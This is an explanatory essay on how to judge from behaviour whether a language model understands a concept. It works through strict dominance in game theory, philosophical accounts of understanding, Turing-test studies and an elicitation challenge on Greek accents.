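# How to judge from its behaviour whether an AI model understands a concept

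## What the claim says

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People who use one often conclude that it does or doesn't understand some concept, and researchers make similar claims about concepts such as irony, gravity or a point of game theory. These judgements can affect decisions such as whether a health service accepts a chatbot as a therapist. Usually the only evidence is what the model has written. Deciding whether that evidence is good enough takes both experiment and philosophy, and starts with working out what the claim means.

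Informed people disagree about what it means for a model to understand something. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and several other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed language model of its type. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) describe the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. Some participants thought understanding required intentions, or the ability to act on requests in the real world. Some proposed weaker requirements, such as not being fooled by trick inputs that confuse a machine but not a person. Others looked for a grasp of cause and effect. A few thought the question was irrelevant because people manage many tasks with little or no understanding. For example, someone who spoke no French had recently won the French Scrabble championship. The participants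 were all discussing the same model, so at least part of their disagreement was about the meaning of "understanding".

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The model adds one token to the end of the sequence, processes the longer sequence, and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of a model that receives "To be or not to" and assigns the highest probability to "be". The probabilities come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce its prediction error on a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. This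 produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample exchanges, and on replies that people have ranked, turns it into a chatbot.

The model computes its probabilities using only its weights and the prompt, which consists of the question and any instructions, examples or earlier conversation. Changing the prompt changes these probabilities and may change the answer, even when a human reader would say the question is the same.

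A model's answer also depends on chance. Most chatbots draw each token at random, with more probable tokens more likely to come up, rather than always taking the most probable one. Suppose a reply depends on a single token, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. Someone who asks the question in ten fresh conversations should expect about eight replies of "yes" and two of "no". Two people who each ask once may get different answers, and both answers are genuine. Strictly speaking, "the model's answer" is a spread of answers with different frequencies, and a single transcript is one draw from it.

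The way a model generates text does not settle whether it understands anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system which only predicts tokens cannot understand anything. The inference mistakes a system's training objective for a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores later training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction. But they also write that good performance is "at best defeasible evidence" of an underlying ability, meaning that further facts could undermine that evidence.

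### A concept, and what it is to understand one

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), but philosophers disagree about what they are. Many philosophers, and most cognitive scientists, take a concept to be a representation in the mind. Others take it to be an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Still others take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings of words, which exist whether or not anybody has them in mind.

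The disagreement over whether concepts are abilities or representations affects where one would look for a concept in a machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that it can make sense to say a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in its program represents that thought. People who take concepts to be abilities can readily accept this, but those who take them to be representations will want to inspect the program.

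Many everyday concepts resist definition, which makes it hard to say when a machine has applied one wrongly. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, supplies a concept without that drawback. A *strictly dominant strategy* is an option that gives a player a better result than any other option would, whatever the other players do. In symbols, option s* is strictly dominant for player i if

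uᵢ(s*, t) > uᵢ(s, t)

for every other option s open to i and every combination t of choices by the other players, where uᵢ is the payoff to player i. In the following table Ann chooses a row and Ben a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |

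If Ben plays Left, Ann gets 5 from Bottom and 3 from Top. If he plays Right, she gets 2 from Bottom and 1 from Top. Bottom is better for her either way, so it is her strictly dominant strategy. Ben has none, because Right is better for him if Ann plays Top (4 against 2) and Left is better if she plays Bottom (1 against 0).

Suppose someone shows the table to a chatbot, M, and asks whether Ann has a strictly dominant strategy. M replies that she does and that it is Bottom. M can also recite the definition. Does M understand what a strictly dominant strategy is?

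So far M has shown that it can state a couple of truths, which is not the same as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing next to nothing about why it rains or what rain is. Understanding seems harder to get than such isolated pieces of knowledge, and seems to concern how things connect. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can anticipate how changing one part will or won't affect the others. Several philosophers therefore tie understanding to the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?", though others reply that ordinary knowledge takes much the same abilities. The entry is mainly about understanding the natural world and other people. Applying this to concepts is a further step, but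 a modest one here, because strict dominance is itself a small structure of options, payoffs and comparisons.

We can easily make a what-if question for M by changing Ann's payoff in the bottom right cell from 2 to 1 and asking whether she still has a strictly dominant strategy. Bottom is still better if Ben plays Left, but if he plays Right both her options now give 1, so she no longer has one. Someone who understands the concept can work this out unaided, unlike someone who has only learned that the answer to this table is Bottom.

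Asking M whether it understands a concept is no substitute for testing it. People are poor judges of their own understanding. Many believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, until they have to explain it. There is no obvious reason to trust a chatbot's report of its own understanding more than a person's.

### Which system, and which target

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a review article of 2026, treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. Every claim then has the form "S understands T", and it remains vague until somebody has filled in both letters. They distinguish four levels at which one can specify the system. Applied to the example, the levels look like this:

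| Level | What it covers | The question about strict dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or whole class of models | Do language models understand it? |
| Trained system | One particular model after training, its weights frozen | Does M understand it? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with outside help while it works, such as tools, the internet or a person's instructions | Does M understand it when a tutor tells it to compare payoffs column by column? |
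| Distributed system | The model and its helpers as a single unit | Do M and the tutor, as a pair, understand it? |

People constantly switch between these levels, usually without noticing. If M answers correctly only after the tutor has told it what to compare, the success belongs to M with help, or to the pair, and a report that credits M alone leaves out the tutor's contribution. Claims about the whole class are riskier still. A good performance by M cannot establish that language models in general understand strict dominance, though a single model that did understand it would refute the claim that none can. As Chen and colleagues also note, a commercial product that looks like one model may pass different questions to different models. The user then does not know which trained system answered, and can only make claims about the product.

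The claim also needs to specify the concept precisely. "Language" could mean word meanings or syntax, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other. "Game theory" covers far more than strict dominance, which in turn covers more than strict dominance in two-by-two tables.

### What understanding might consist in

Once S and T are specified, the word "understands" still needs an account. Chen and colleagues sort the possible accounts into two families and describe two further requirements, either of which can be added. They don't recommend a particular account, and they allow that several senses of the word may be legitimate at once.

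*Model-based* accounts locate understanding in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. Freeborn (2026) offers a recent one in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On his account, a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect that model to the target, and the model and principles together support reliable prediction. He argues that present deep-learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. For instance, their understanding does little to unify different phenomena. A difficulty for model-based accounts is specifying which internal properties matter and how anyone could detect them. A representation also seems insufficient for understanding if it does not guide what the system does.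 If a scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person commonly misapplied it, most of us would hesitate to say that they understood it.

On *ability-based* accounts, understanding a concept means being able to do things with it, such as make predictions, solve problems, answer what-if questions and recognise new instances. These accounts build on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, which suggests that a person understands "bottle" when they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. They also fit the way engineers test models. But it is hard to tell from a performance which ability a system has. M's answers to some questions about tables are, on their own, compatible with an ability to find strictly dominant strategies in general, only in small tables, or only in small tables where the players have English names.

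The first additional requirement is a suitable *causal history*. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A second Alex, whom the therapist has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If it seems right that the therapist understands the first Alex and not the second, then history matters, because nothing else distinguishes the two cases. Philosophers disagree about similar cases involving people. Jonathan Kvanvig describes a dyslexic person who reads a history book full of errors and happens to misread them as truths. Kvanvig thinks the reader could still come to understand the period, but Duncan Pritchard and others think this kind of luck rules out understanding.

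The other addition is *subjective experience*. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is, she means that the girl has not experienced it, not that she has failed to learn the definition.

How much these additions matter depends on the concept. The demand for experience is plausible for love or grief, and anyone who accepts it can reject the claim about a chatbot without testing it, unless they think chatbots have experiences. The demand looks weak for strict dominance, since no particular feeling goes with comparing 5 with 3. There is also no object in the world, like a patient or a strawberry, that M should have been in contact with. M's connection to the concept comes through the people who wrote its training texts, who had the concept and used it, and most students of game theory have roughly the same connection. The claims about M below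 leave out both additions. Anyone who disagrees should say so at the start, because no test score will meet the objection.

### When a score is understanding, and when it is only evidence of it

Chen and colleagues' most useful distinction is between what *constitutes* understanding and what is only *evidence* for it. They illustrate it with two imaginary programs that each take a number of seconds and predict how far an object will have fallen.

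LOOK-UP finds the distance an object has fallen by reading it from a finite table of observations, which lists the metres fallen after one second, after two, and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics, using d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula leaves out air friction, while LOOK-UP's entries record how far real objects fell.

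Two scientists agree on all these facts. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the assessment is understanding, or at least part of it, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode treats the scores as indirect evidence of understanding. She thinks EQUATION has the deeper understanding because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP's list of numbers leaves implicit at best. Running the assessment again would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how the scores relate to understanding.

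Suppose the next question is how far the object falls in 2.5 seconds, and LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. An ability theorist who cares about new cases can therefore side with Dr Decode without looking inside either program, so the dispute is not simply about whether to judge by behaviour or by internal workings. But that theorist has given up the idea that the original 83% settled anything.

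That concession is close to what researchers do in practice. When they test a model on a set of reasoning problems and conclude that it can or cannot reason, they treat the set as a sample of something larger. Certain facts, called defeaters, can then remove the support that the score gave to their conclusion. If somebody had copied the assessment's answers into LOOK-UP beforehand, its score would be no evidence of how it handles other inputs. Dr Benchmark would have to treat the copying as irrelevant if he held to the extreme version of his view, because the score would be just as high.

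Exams designed for people can also provide evidence of understanding, and they rely on assumptions that usually go unstated. Chen and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. A high mark is a good sign in a graduate because people who earn one tend to have relevant knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. GPT-4 has scored in the top 10% without any legal experience, and its score does not by itself show that it has the general ability the same score indicates in a person. An unreviewed talk abstract, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a mark that would show understanding in a person is weak evidence of understanding in the machine.

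Some definitions try to avoid all this by considering only performance. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) say that a model *functionally understands* a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. By this standard, they count today's chess engines as understanding chess. Their second definition, *conscious understanding*, requires the same performance and also subjective experience. They aim to explain the debate about language models rather than take a side in it, and they think the two sides hold different definitions. To find out which one a reader holds, they describe Z, a chatbot that does superbly on every test anyone could devise and seems to experience nothing, and ask whether Z understands.

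The functional definition is clear enough for many purposes, but it can lead to the same verdict as Dr Benchmark's. If the task is the falling-objects assessment and a human expert would score 80% on it, LOOK-UP functionally understands the task and EQUATION does not. Goldstein and Stanovsky respond to the problem of look-up tables by requiring Z to succeed on *all* possible tests. They argue that a finite memory cannot hold answers to the unlimited number of meaningful texts that a human language allows, so a system that relied on memory would fail somewhere. A system that relied on accidental correlations would also fail somewhere.

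As a point about Z this is fair, since Z succeeds everywhere by stipulation. M does not. Whoever examines M has a finite pile of answers and must infer from them how M would do on the questions nobody asked. So even for someone who believes that understanding is nothing over and above performance, an actual test result is evidence about the performance that would count. (The comparison with an expert also sets a strange bar. A student who handles most cases of strict dominance correctly, but fewer than a professor of game theory, surely understands it to some degree.)

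### Three claims about M

Chen and colleagues turn their distinctions into a five-step procedure for evaluating a claim about understanding. The steps below take M as the subject.

1. Specify the system. Here it is M alone, as a trained model, with no tools and no tutor.
2. Specify the target, which is strict dominance and not game theory at large.
3. Say which notion of understanding is in play, internal model, ability or a mixture, and whether a particular history or experience is also necessary.
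4. Check the evidence against that notion and against the scope of the claim. Where the evidence falls short, narrow the system or the target until it fits.
5. State that the system does, or does not, understand the target.

After the fourth step, the examiner may have to return to the first or second, and often ends up with a smaller claim than the one that prompted the inquiry. Three claims about M are worth separating.

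The *narrow claim*, by far the easiest to defend, is that M answers a stated kind of question correctly under stated conditions. For example, when shown a two-by-two table laid out like the one above, in which Ann has a strictly dominant strategy, M names that strategy. Only wrong answers to questions of exactly this kind count against the claim. Because M's answers vary from one draw to the next, a single wrong answer refutes the claim only if it was that M is always right, so the claim should include how often M must be right. The claim would still hold if M failed completely on tables with three rows, on stories, or on Ben's half of the same table.

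Most people who say that M understands strict dominance mean more than this. The *broad claim* is that M applies the concept correctly to new cases, however they are ordinarily worded. Suppose a baker is deciding whether to open on Sundays, and she will earn more by opening whether the rival across the street opens or stays shut. This description uses no table or technical terms, but opening is her strictly dominant strategy, and M should be able to say so. M should also notice when there isn't one. If the baker would earn exactly the same either way when the rival stays shut, opening is no longer strictly dominant, because a strictly dominant strategy must earn her more whatever the rival does. Repeated errors in cases that a person with the concept would get right count against the broad claim. A rare error counts for little, as it would with a person. Correct answers support the claim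 but can't prove it, since there are always more cases.

Unlike these two claims, the *explanatory claim* gives a reason for M's success. It holds that M gets the answers right because it has an internal grasp of how the concept is put together, and not through memory or a shortcut. Evidence that something else produces the right answers counts against it. For strict dominance, an unusually good candidate is the rule "choose the option that contains the player's own largest payoff". This rule doesn't compare Ann's options under each of Ben's choices, but it is never wrong on tables where a strictly dominant strategy exists. If the largest payoff were in some other row, the dominant row would have to contain a still larger number in the same column, which is impossible. M could therefore follow this rule and score 100% on the tables that the narrow claim describes without any grasp of dominance.

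Ben's payoffs can help reveal whether a model is following the rule. His largest payoff is 4, under Right, so a model that followed the rule would say that Right is his strictly dominant strategy, although he has none. One such answer might have many causes. But if M repeatedly chose the option with the largest payoff when it answered wrongly, the shortcut would become the better explanation of its right answers too, and we would have to reject both the broad claim and the explanatory one.

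Either the broad claim or the explanatory claim can be true while the other is false. A system might apply the concept correctly in every ordinary case by means that nobody would call a grasp of it. Ned Block and John Searle use this possibility in different ways, Block in his imaginary look-up machine and Searle in his Chinese Room. The broad claim would then be true and the explanatory claim false, and whether the system *understood* would depend on the choice between ability and internal model at step three. Or M might compare Ann's payoffs column by column whenever it is given a table, yet fail to recognise the same structure in the story of the baker. The explanatory claim would then be true of its success with tables, but the broad claim would be false. An explanatory claim should therefore name the success that it explains.

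## When ordinary judgement is enough

Most people who say that a chatbot understands something have asked it a question and got a sensible answer, without running any tests. We judge one another the same way. For example, we decide that a colleague knows what a deadline is without testing them. Several philosophers think that judging this way gives us good reason to believe such claims, even about a language model. They are partly right, but how far to trust these judgements depends on what people are good at noticing and on how much they are claiming.

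### The case for everyday attribution

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what people do when they attribute mental states. They take what he called the *intentional stance*, treating something as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) gives the example of a person running towards a bus stop. An observer who supposes the runner wants to catch the bus can predict that she will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about her muscles or neurons.

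Van Dijk extends this idea to language models in a chapter first published with three co-authors in 2023. On this pragmatic view, nobody observes another person's understanding directly. We attribute it because doing so helps us make sense of behaviour and get things done, and the same reason can apply to a chatbot. A user who thinks a chatbot has confused two people with the same surname knows how to reword the question, whereas a list of the model's weights would not help. The stance does not suit every complicated machine. Engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physics. Scientists may also have reason not to attribute understanding to a model when users can, because they want a theory of the model that is simple, broad and consistent with what other fields have found about minds.

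If it is useful to say that a model understands a concept, that is a clearer reason to talk that way than to believe it. But if we say that M understands strict dominance in order to predict M's answers, we can test the statement by checking how often those predictions are right.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that everyday attributions are not only useful but also count as evidence, unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who said that if we had written to a pen-pal for a lifetime, we would not need to see him to infer that he had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to refuse the same inference about a machine that wrote just as well, merely because it was a machine. On their view, the default is to attribute a mind, and anyone who objects has to give such a reason. In one of their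 examples, a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor then has to consider whether he cheated or memorised questions that she had used before.

Grzankowski and colleagues apply this argument only to mental states that require little, such as knowledge, belief and desire. One account they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor says that to believe something is to have an internal state with the right content and the right role in causing behaviour. Consciousness requires much more, so everyday opinion about it is weaker evidence. They don't say which group understanding belongs to, but understanding strict dominance requires little if it is an ability to answer questions about it. They admit that Fodor's account may be incomplete as a theory of human belief, but argue that a model that met its conditions would still have a simpler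 but real mental state. A similarly simple kind of understanding would cover most of what users want to say about chatbots.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the far bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from the observation that if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that understands questions knows what words mean, anything that answers reliably knows things, anything that knows things has beliefs, and so on. A reader can accept the observation and reject any of the later steps. Their defence of starting with the observation is the relevant part here. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. We don't first settle what a language is or what understanding is, and both questions are still open.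 Similarly, biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog.

Cappelen and Dever answer sceptics by arguing that people are excellent detectors of minds. People hardly ever treat a person as mindless or a refrigerator as a thinker, and Cappelen and Dever would put their reliability well above 99%. Very many people, using this ability, judge that chatbots say and believe things. Their judgements are a great deal of strong evidence that chatbots do, so we should believe it unless something outweighs that evidence. On this argument, the behaviour is evidence of a mind but does not constitute one. Cappelen and Dever are therefore unmoved by thought experiments about mindless machines that talk perfectly. The bare possibility of such a machine does not outweigh the evidence, just as the bare possibility that Jones is innocent does not clear him when we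 find him standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand.

They also deny that users are speaking loosely, like someone who says it is noon at 11:55. To show how widespread the habit is, they cite a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues that measured how far the wording of more than 600,000 research papers treated things as human. Such wording had become steadily more common, and it was most common in papers about language models. The study is good evidence of how people talk, but it can't show that they are right.

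The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 99%, because it reflects people's record with other people, dogs, trees and refrigerators, which are mostly easy cases. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so somebody who could detect only fluent conversation would have done about as well as somebody who could detect minds. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry, that we may only be good at recognising people, and reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. This suggests that we don't rely on familiar bodies, but we may still rely on fluency, since most of those creatures talk. Knowing that something has a mind also tells us little about which concepts it understands. Teachers never doubt that their pupils have minds, but they still set exams to find out what the pupils understand.

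Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that we judge people's understanding because we need to know whom to rely on. We depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, and usually have to choose them before we have seen much of their work. We want them to be competent in unfamiliar conditions, but a record of their past work takes effort to gather and may cover only routine conditions. As a shortcut, we ask for the principle behind something, or pose a what-if question, and infer from a few replies how the person would manage elsewhere. The same replies help us decide whom to learn from. Other signs of understanding are accurate predictions, success on hard new cases, and mistakes that follow a pattern.

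Queloz and Beckmann call these signs fallible, and say they work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without really grasping how the subject fits together. A student who explains strict dominance clearly has probably understood it, because it is hard to explain otherwise. But M may be able to explain it without understanding it, because it has been trained on vast amounts of text that people wrote. Queloz and Beckmann also expect systems trained only for accurate prediction to end up with understanding that is powerful but too complicated to communicate, so a poor explanation from such a system would not show that it gets cases wrong.

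### The ELIZA effect and Turing's test

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for patterns in what the user typed and replied from templates. Such a program might respond to any mention of the user's mother by asking to hear more about the family, although nothing in it represents what a mother is. The *ELIZA effect* is people's tendency to attribute understanding to a program because its output resembles what a person would say. A user can know that she is typing to a machine and still feel that it understands her problem.

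ELIZA seems to be a counterexample to the claim that people are good at detecting minds. Cappelen and Dever reply that it fooled few people, and not for long. In the case they consider perhaps the most persuasive, a vice-president who did not know he was writing to ELIZA answered "this is ridiculous" after four sentences. They claim reliability only for considered judgement, which takes some time and exposure. People have now spent far longer with modern chatbots than anyone spent being deceived by ELIZA.

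Experiments suggest that five minutes of conversation is not always enough to tell a machine from a person. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator, conversing in writing, can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant hold two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. They preregistered the experiment and ran it on two separate populations. Random guessing would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

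| System | Role in the test | How often participants picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Prompted to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Same persona prompt | 56% |
| ELIZA | Baseline for comparison | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Baseline for comparison | 21% |

Participants who talked to GPT-4.5 and a real person identified the real person only 27% of the time. Participants picked LLaMa as the human 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the real people it was compared with.

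Prompts can change these rates greatly. In an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 passed as human in anywhere from 6% to 50% of conversations, depending on its prompt. The model's grasp of any concept probably didn't vary that much. The bottom two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile with treating the test as a measure of understanding. GPT-4o could explain what a strictly dominant strategy is and ELIZA could not, yet participants took them for human about equally often.

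In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a two-player version of the test, in which each participant talked to a single partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and humans 67%. Their strategies and stated reasons suggested that their judgements depended more on style and social and emotional qualities than on intelligence as people traditionally think of it.

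The judges in these experiments were deciding who was human, and someone who gets that wrong might still be a good judge of whether their partner understood a question. But the results are evidence against the idea that a short conversation reliably exposes a program that understands nothing. More than a fifth of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, even though the participants were there to tell people from machines. A longer conversation would probably have exposed ELIZA more often, but length alone isn't enough. ELIZA fails when someone says something its rules don't cover, which might never happen in a long chat about the user's own troubles.

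### From one answer to the next

After seeing a model answer one question, a user soon forms an opinion about what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of people generalising from a model's right or wrong answers, across 79 tasks from two large collections of test questions. People generalised consistently enough for the researchers to predict their inferences by computer, but those inferences did not always match how language models behave. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could therefore do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it.

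In an invented example, a weak model would answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and a strong model 90. The weak model's limits are obvious, so users give it only 50 questions, and it gets 49 of them right. The strong model impresses its users, who don't know when to stop trusting it, so they give it all 100 and get 10 wrong answers. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, the weak model scores 49 − 1 = 48 and the strong one 90 − 10 = 80. If each wrong answer loses ten points instead, the weak model scores 49 − 10 = 39 and the strong one 90 − 100 = −10.

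GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study is no guide to what current models get wrong. The mechanism may well still apply, because it depends on the gap between what a model can do and what people expect of it, and better models do not automatically close that gap. Our expectations come from dealing with other people. A person who can find the strictly dominant strategy in a table with five rows and five columns can nearly always see why the baker should open on Sundays. Until somebody tests M, we can only guess whether the same is true of it. This is also a problem for the intentional stance, which is justified by the good predictions it produces, because people's predictions about language models can be systematically wrong.

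### Whether correct use is all there is

Someone might reply that if the answers are right, across the whole range of cases, there is nothing left to ask. Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use seems to point this way. Queloz and Beckmann quote a modern version from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who says that a student of mathematics should not wait for some "inner light" to go on, but should practise the moves until he has mastered them. On this view, the mastery is the understanding. (Queloz and Beckmann disagree, because two people with identical records can differ in how they think, and so in how they will handle new cases.)

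Others who start from Wittgenstein deny that producing correct sentences amounts to using them. He called the shared activities in which words have their meaning *language games*. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that taking part in one means being answerable to the other players. If a student asserts that Bottom is Ann's strictly dominant strategy, other people can challenge her, and she has to defend the claim or withdraw it. When M produces the same sentence, only people decide whether it is correct and answer for the consequences, so M is not a player even though its sentences enter the game. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, similarly distinguishes understanding as a symptom of an inner state, which is roughly what tests measure, from understanding as a signal that offers a social commitment. The commitment matters when, for example, a computer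 rejects somebody's loan application, because the applicant wants to know why, and who will take responsibility if the reasons are bad.

A defender of correct use can reply that chatbots do give reasons. When asked why Ann should play Bottom, M can compare her payoffs column by column, and it can correct its answer if someone points out a mistake. Schlangen accepts that normal engineering may produce systems that give justifications, and doubts only whether commitment can exist without people behind it. Fenoglio's stricter criterion concerns a system's standing among people, so no behaviour could meet it. To a defender of use, this looks like a change of subject, because a user who asks whether M understands strict dominance usually wants to know what M will get right.

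Fenoglio's side can answer that M cannot get something right by itself, because a sentence counts as a right or wrong move only when somebody holds it to a standard. They can add that talk of the model's understanding obscures who is applying that standard. Both sides can cite Brandom in support, since he also ties meaning to the practice of giving and asking for reasons. They disagree about how much of that practice is part of mastering a concept.

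If M names the strictly dominant strategy in tables like Ann's at least 95 times in 100, both sides can accept that narrow claim and still disagree about whether to call it understanding. They can also agree that, if people have to do the checking, the verdict of someone who can't check is worth very little.

### Five conditions

Ordinary judgement is enough to support a claim of understanding when all of the following hold:

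1. The observer has mastered the concept. Mandarin speakers can tell whether Nora speaks Mandarin, but to anyone else, fluent nonsense might sound the same.
2. The observer would notice a mistake. Mastery does not guarantee this. Most adults know what a summary is, but someone who has not read the original won't notice that a summary leaves out its main point.
3. The observer has seen varied uses that nobody rehearsed. ELIZA does best when the conversation keeps to what its rules cover. Three copies of Ann's table with different names in them are close to being one case seen three times.
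4. The claim is narrow and stays near the uses that the observer has seen. People's expectations of a model are least reliable when they move from one kind of question to another.
5. A mistake would cost little. A low cost does not make the evidence any stronger, but it means that weaker evidence will do.

If one of these conditions fails, the model may still understand the concept, but someone will need another way to find out. Even when all five hold, later evidence can undermine the judgement. For instance, the observer might learn that a person had been typing the replies.

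A woman tells a chatbot that she has pulled her canoe up on the bank, and asks how to stop it sliding back. The chatbot suggests tying it to a tree. Later she asks whether the bank opens on public holidays, and it tells her about branch hours. She can judge as well as anyone whether the chatbot understands which "bank" she means, because she speaks English and knows what she meant. If it had confused the two meanings, she would have noticed immediately and could have corrected it in one more message. Over a few weeks, ordinary conversation will supply plenty of variety without anybody planning it.

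She should still ignore replies that fit both senses of "bank". If she asks whether the bank is safe and the chatbot replies "Generally, yes", she can't tell which sense it picked. Her evidence also doesn't show whether the chatbot understands banking.

Now suppose she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. It advises against this and explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The advice is correct, but she has no way of knowing that, because she does not know how the drugs work and would have found an equally well-written wrong explanation just as convincing. Bad advice might do no harm for days, and she might never connect the harm with the advice. After one answer about one pair of drugs, she is tempted to rely on the chatbot for the next pair too, and she could end up in hospital if that answer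 is wrong.

She can tell that the chatbot understood her question, because its reply took into account that she was already taking one drug and was thinking of adding another. That reply doesn't settle whether the chatbot understands drug interactions. A pharmacist reading it would probably spot a mistake, but would still have seen only one answer, about a well-known pair of drugs, and would have to ask the chatbot more questions before telling anyone to rely on it.

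## When experts must question the model and mark its answers

A pharmacist can check the chatbot's advice about warfarin, and she also knows which questions might reveal a mistake. For example, she could ask about two drugs that are safe together for most people but not for someone with kidney disease. Her expertise helps because ordinary users overlook mistakes in fields they don't know and ask only about the cases that happen to come up.

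The pharmacist may know very little about language models, though. If the chatbot answers badly, she may conclude that it doesn't understand drug interactions, when the real cause is that somebody switched off the setting that lets it reason before it replies. Avoiding that error takes someone who knows the model. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, by choosing its prompt, examples or tools, or by training it further. People who are good at it correct a different weakness of ordinary judgement, which is to assume that the answers a model happened to give under its current settings are the best it can do.

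"Expert elicitation" can mean questioning and marking by people who know the subject, or elicitation by people who know the model. In decision analysis, it means collecting experts' own estimates. Someone who can do one of the first two jobs often can't do the other, and a piece of Greek homework shows what happens in that case.

### The Greek accents

In *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), Filan describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from his Ancient Greek textbook. After a week of studying the language, he could see that some of the answers were wrong. The model corrected them when he gave it fairly specific hints. In April 2026 he challenged readers of the forum LessWrong who knew no Greek to get a fully correct answer from Opus 4.6. They could give the model every Greek textbook or have it teach them the language, but they could not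 learn Greek from anyone else or tell the model the answer.

Filan kept the nature of the mistakes secret until a later post, *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*. The mistakes were in the accents, which change according to the neighbouring words. The Greek for "letters" is γράμματα. Before εἰσιν ("are"), a word takes an extra accent on its last vowel, roughly when the vowel before that has no accent. So "A and B are letters" needs γράμματά εἰσιν, with two accents on the first word. Many entries had γράμματα εἰσιν. The textbook printed the correct form in the next sentence of the exercise.

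Someone who doesn't know Greek can't tell whether the difference between γράμματα and γράμματά is an error, an optional spelling or the result of a rule that applies to one sentence and not the other. Most people wouldn't even notice the difference, because the words were nearly always right and they would have no reason to check the accents.

Filan received a little over 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 was correct. Most entrants either told the model to check its work or generated many answers and had the model pick the best. Both techniques are sensible in general, but Opus 4.6 hardly ever checked the accents. For some words it never produced the correct form, so the right answer was not among the candidates. Filan thought these entries did worse on average than his plain prompt with extended thinking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent about $100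 on running the model and also failed.

Asking other models for a second opinion didn't help either. One reader got a set of answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked Claude, ChatGPT and a second Gemini account to check them rigorously, and all three approved them. But by Filan's rule, the seventh sentence should have σύμφωνά εἰσιν ("are consonants") instead of σύμφωνα εἰσιν, although the sixth applies the same rule correctly.

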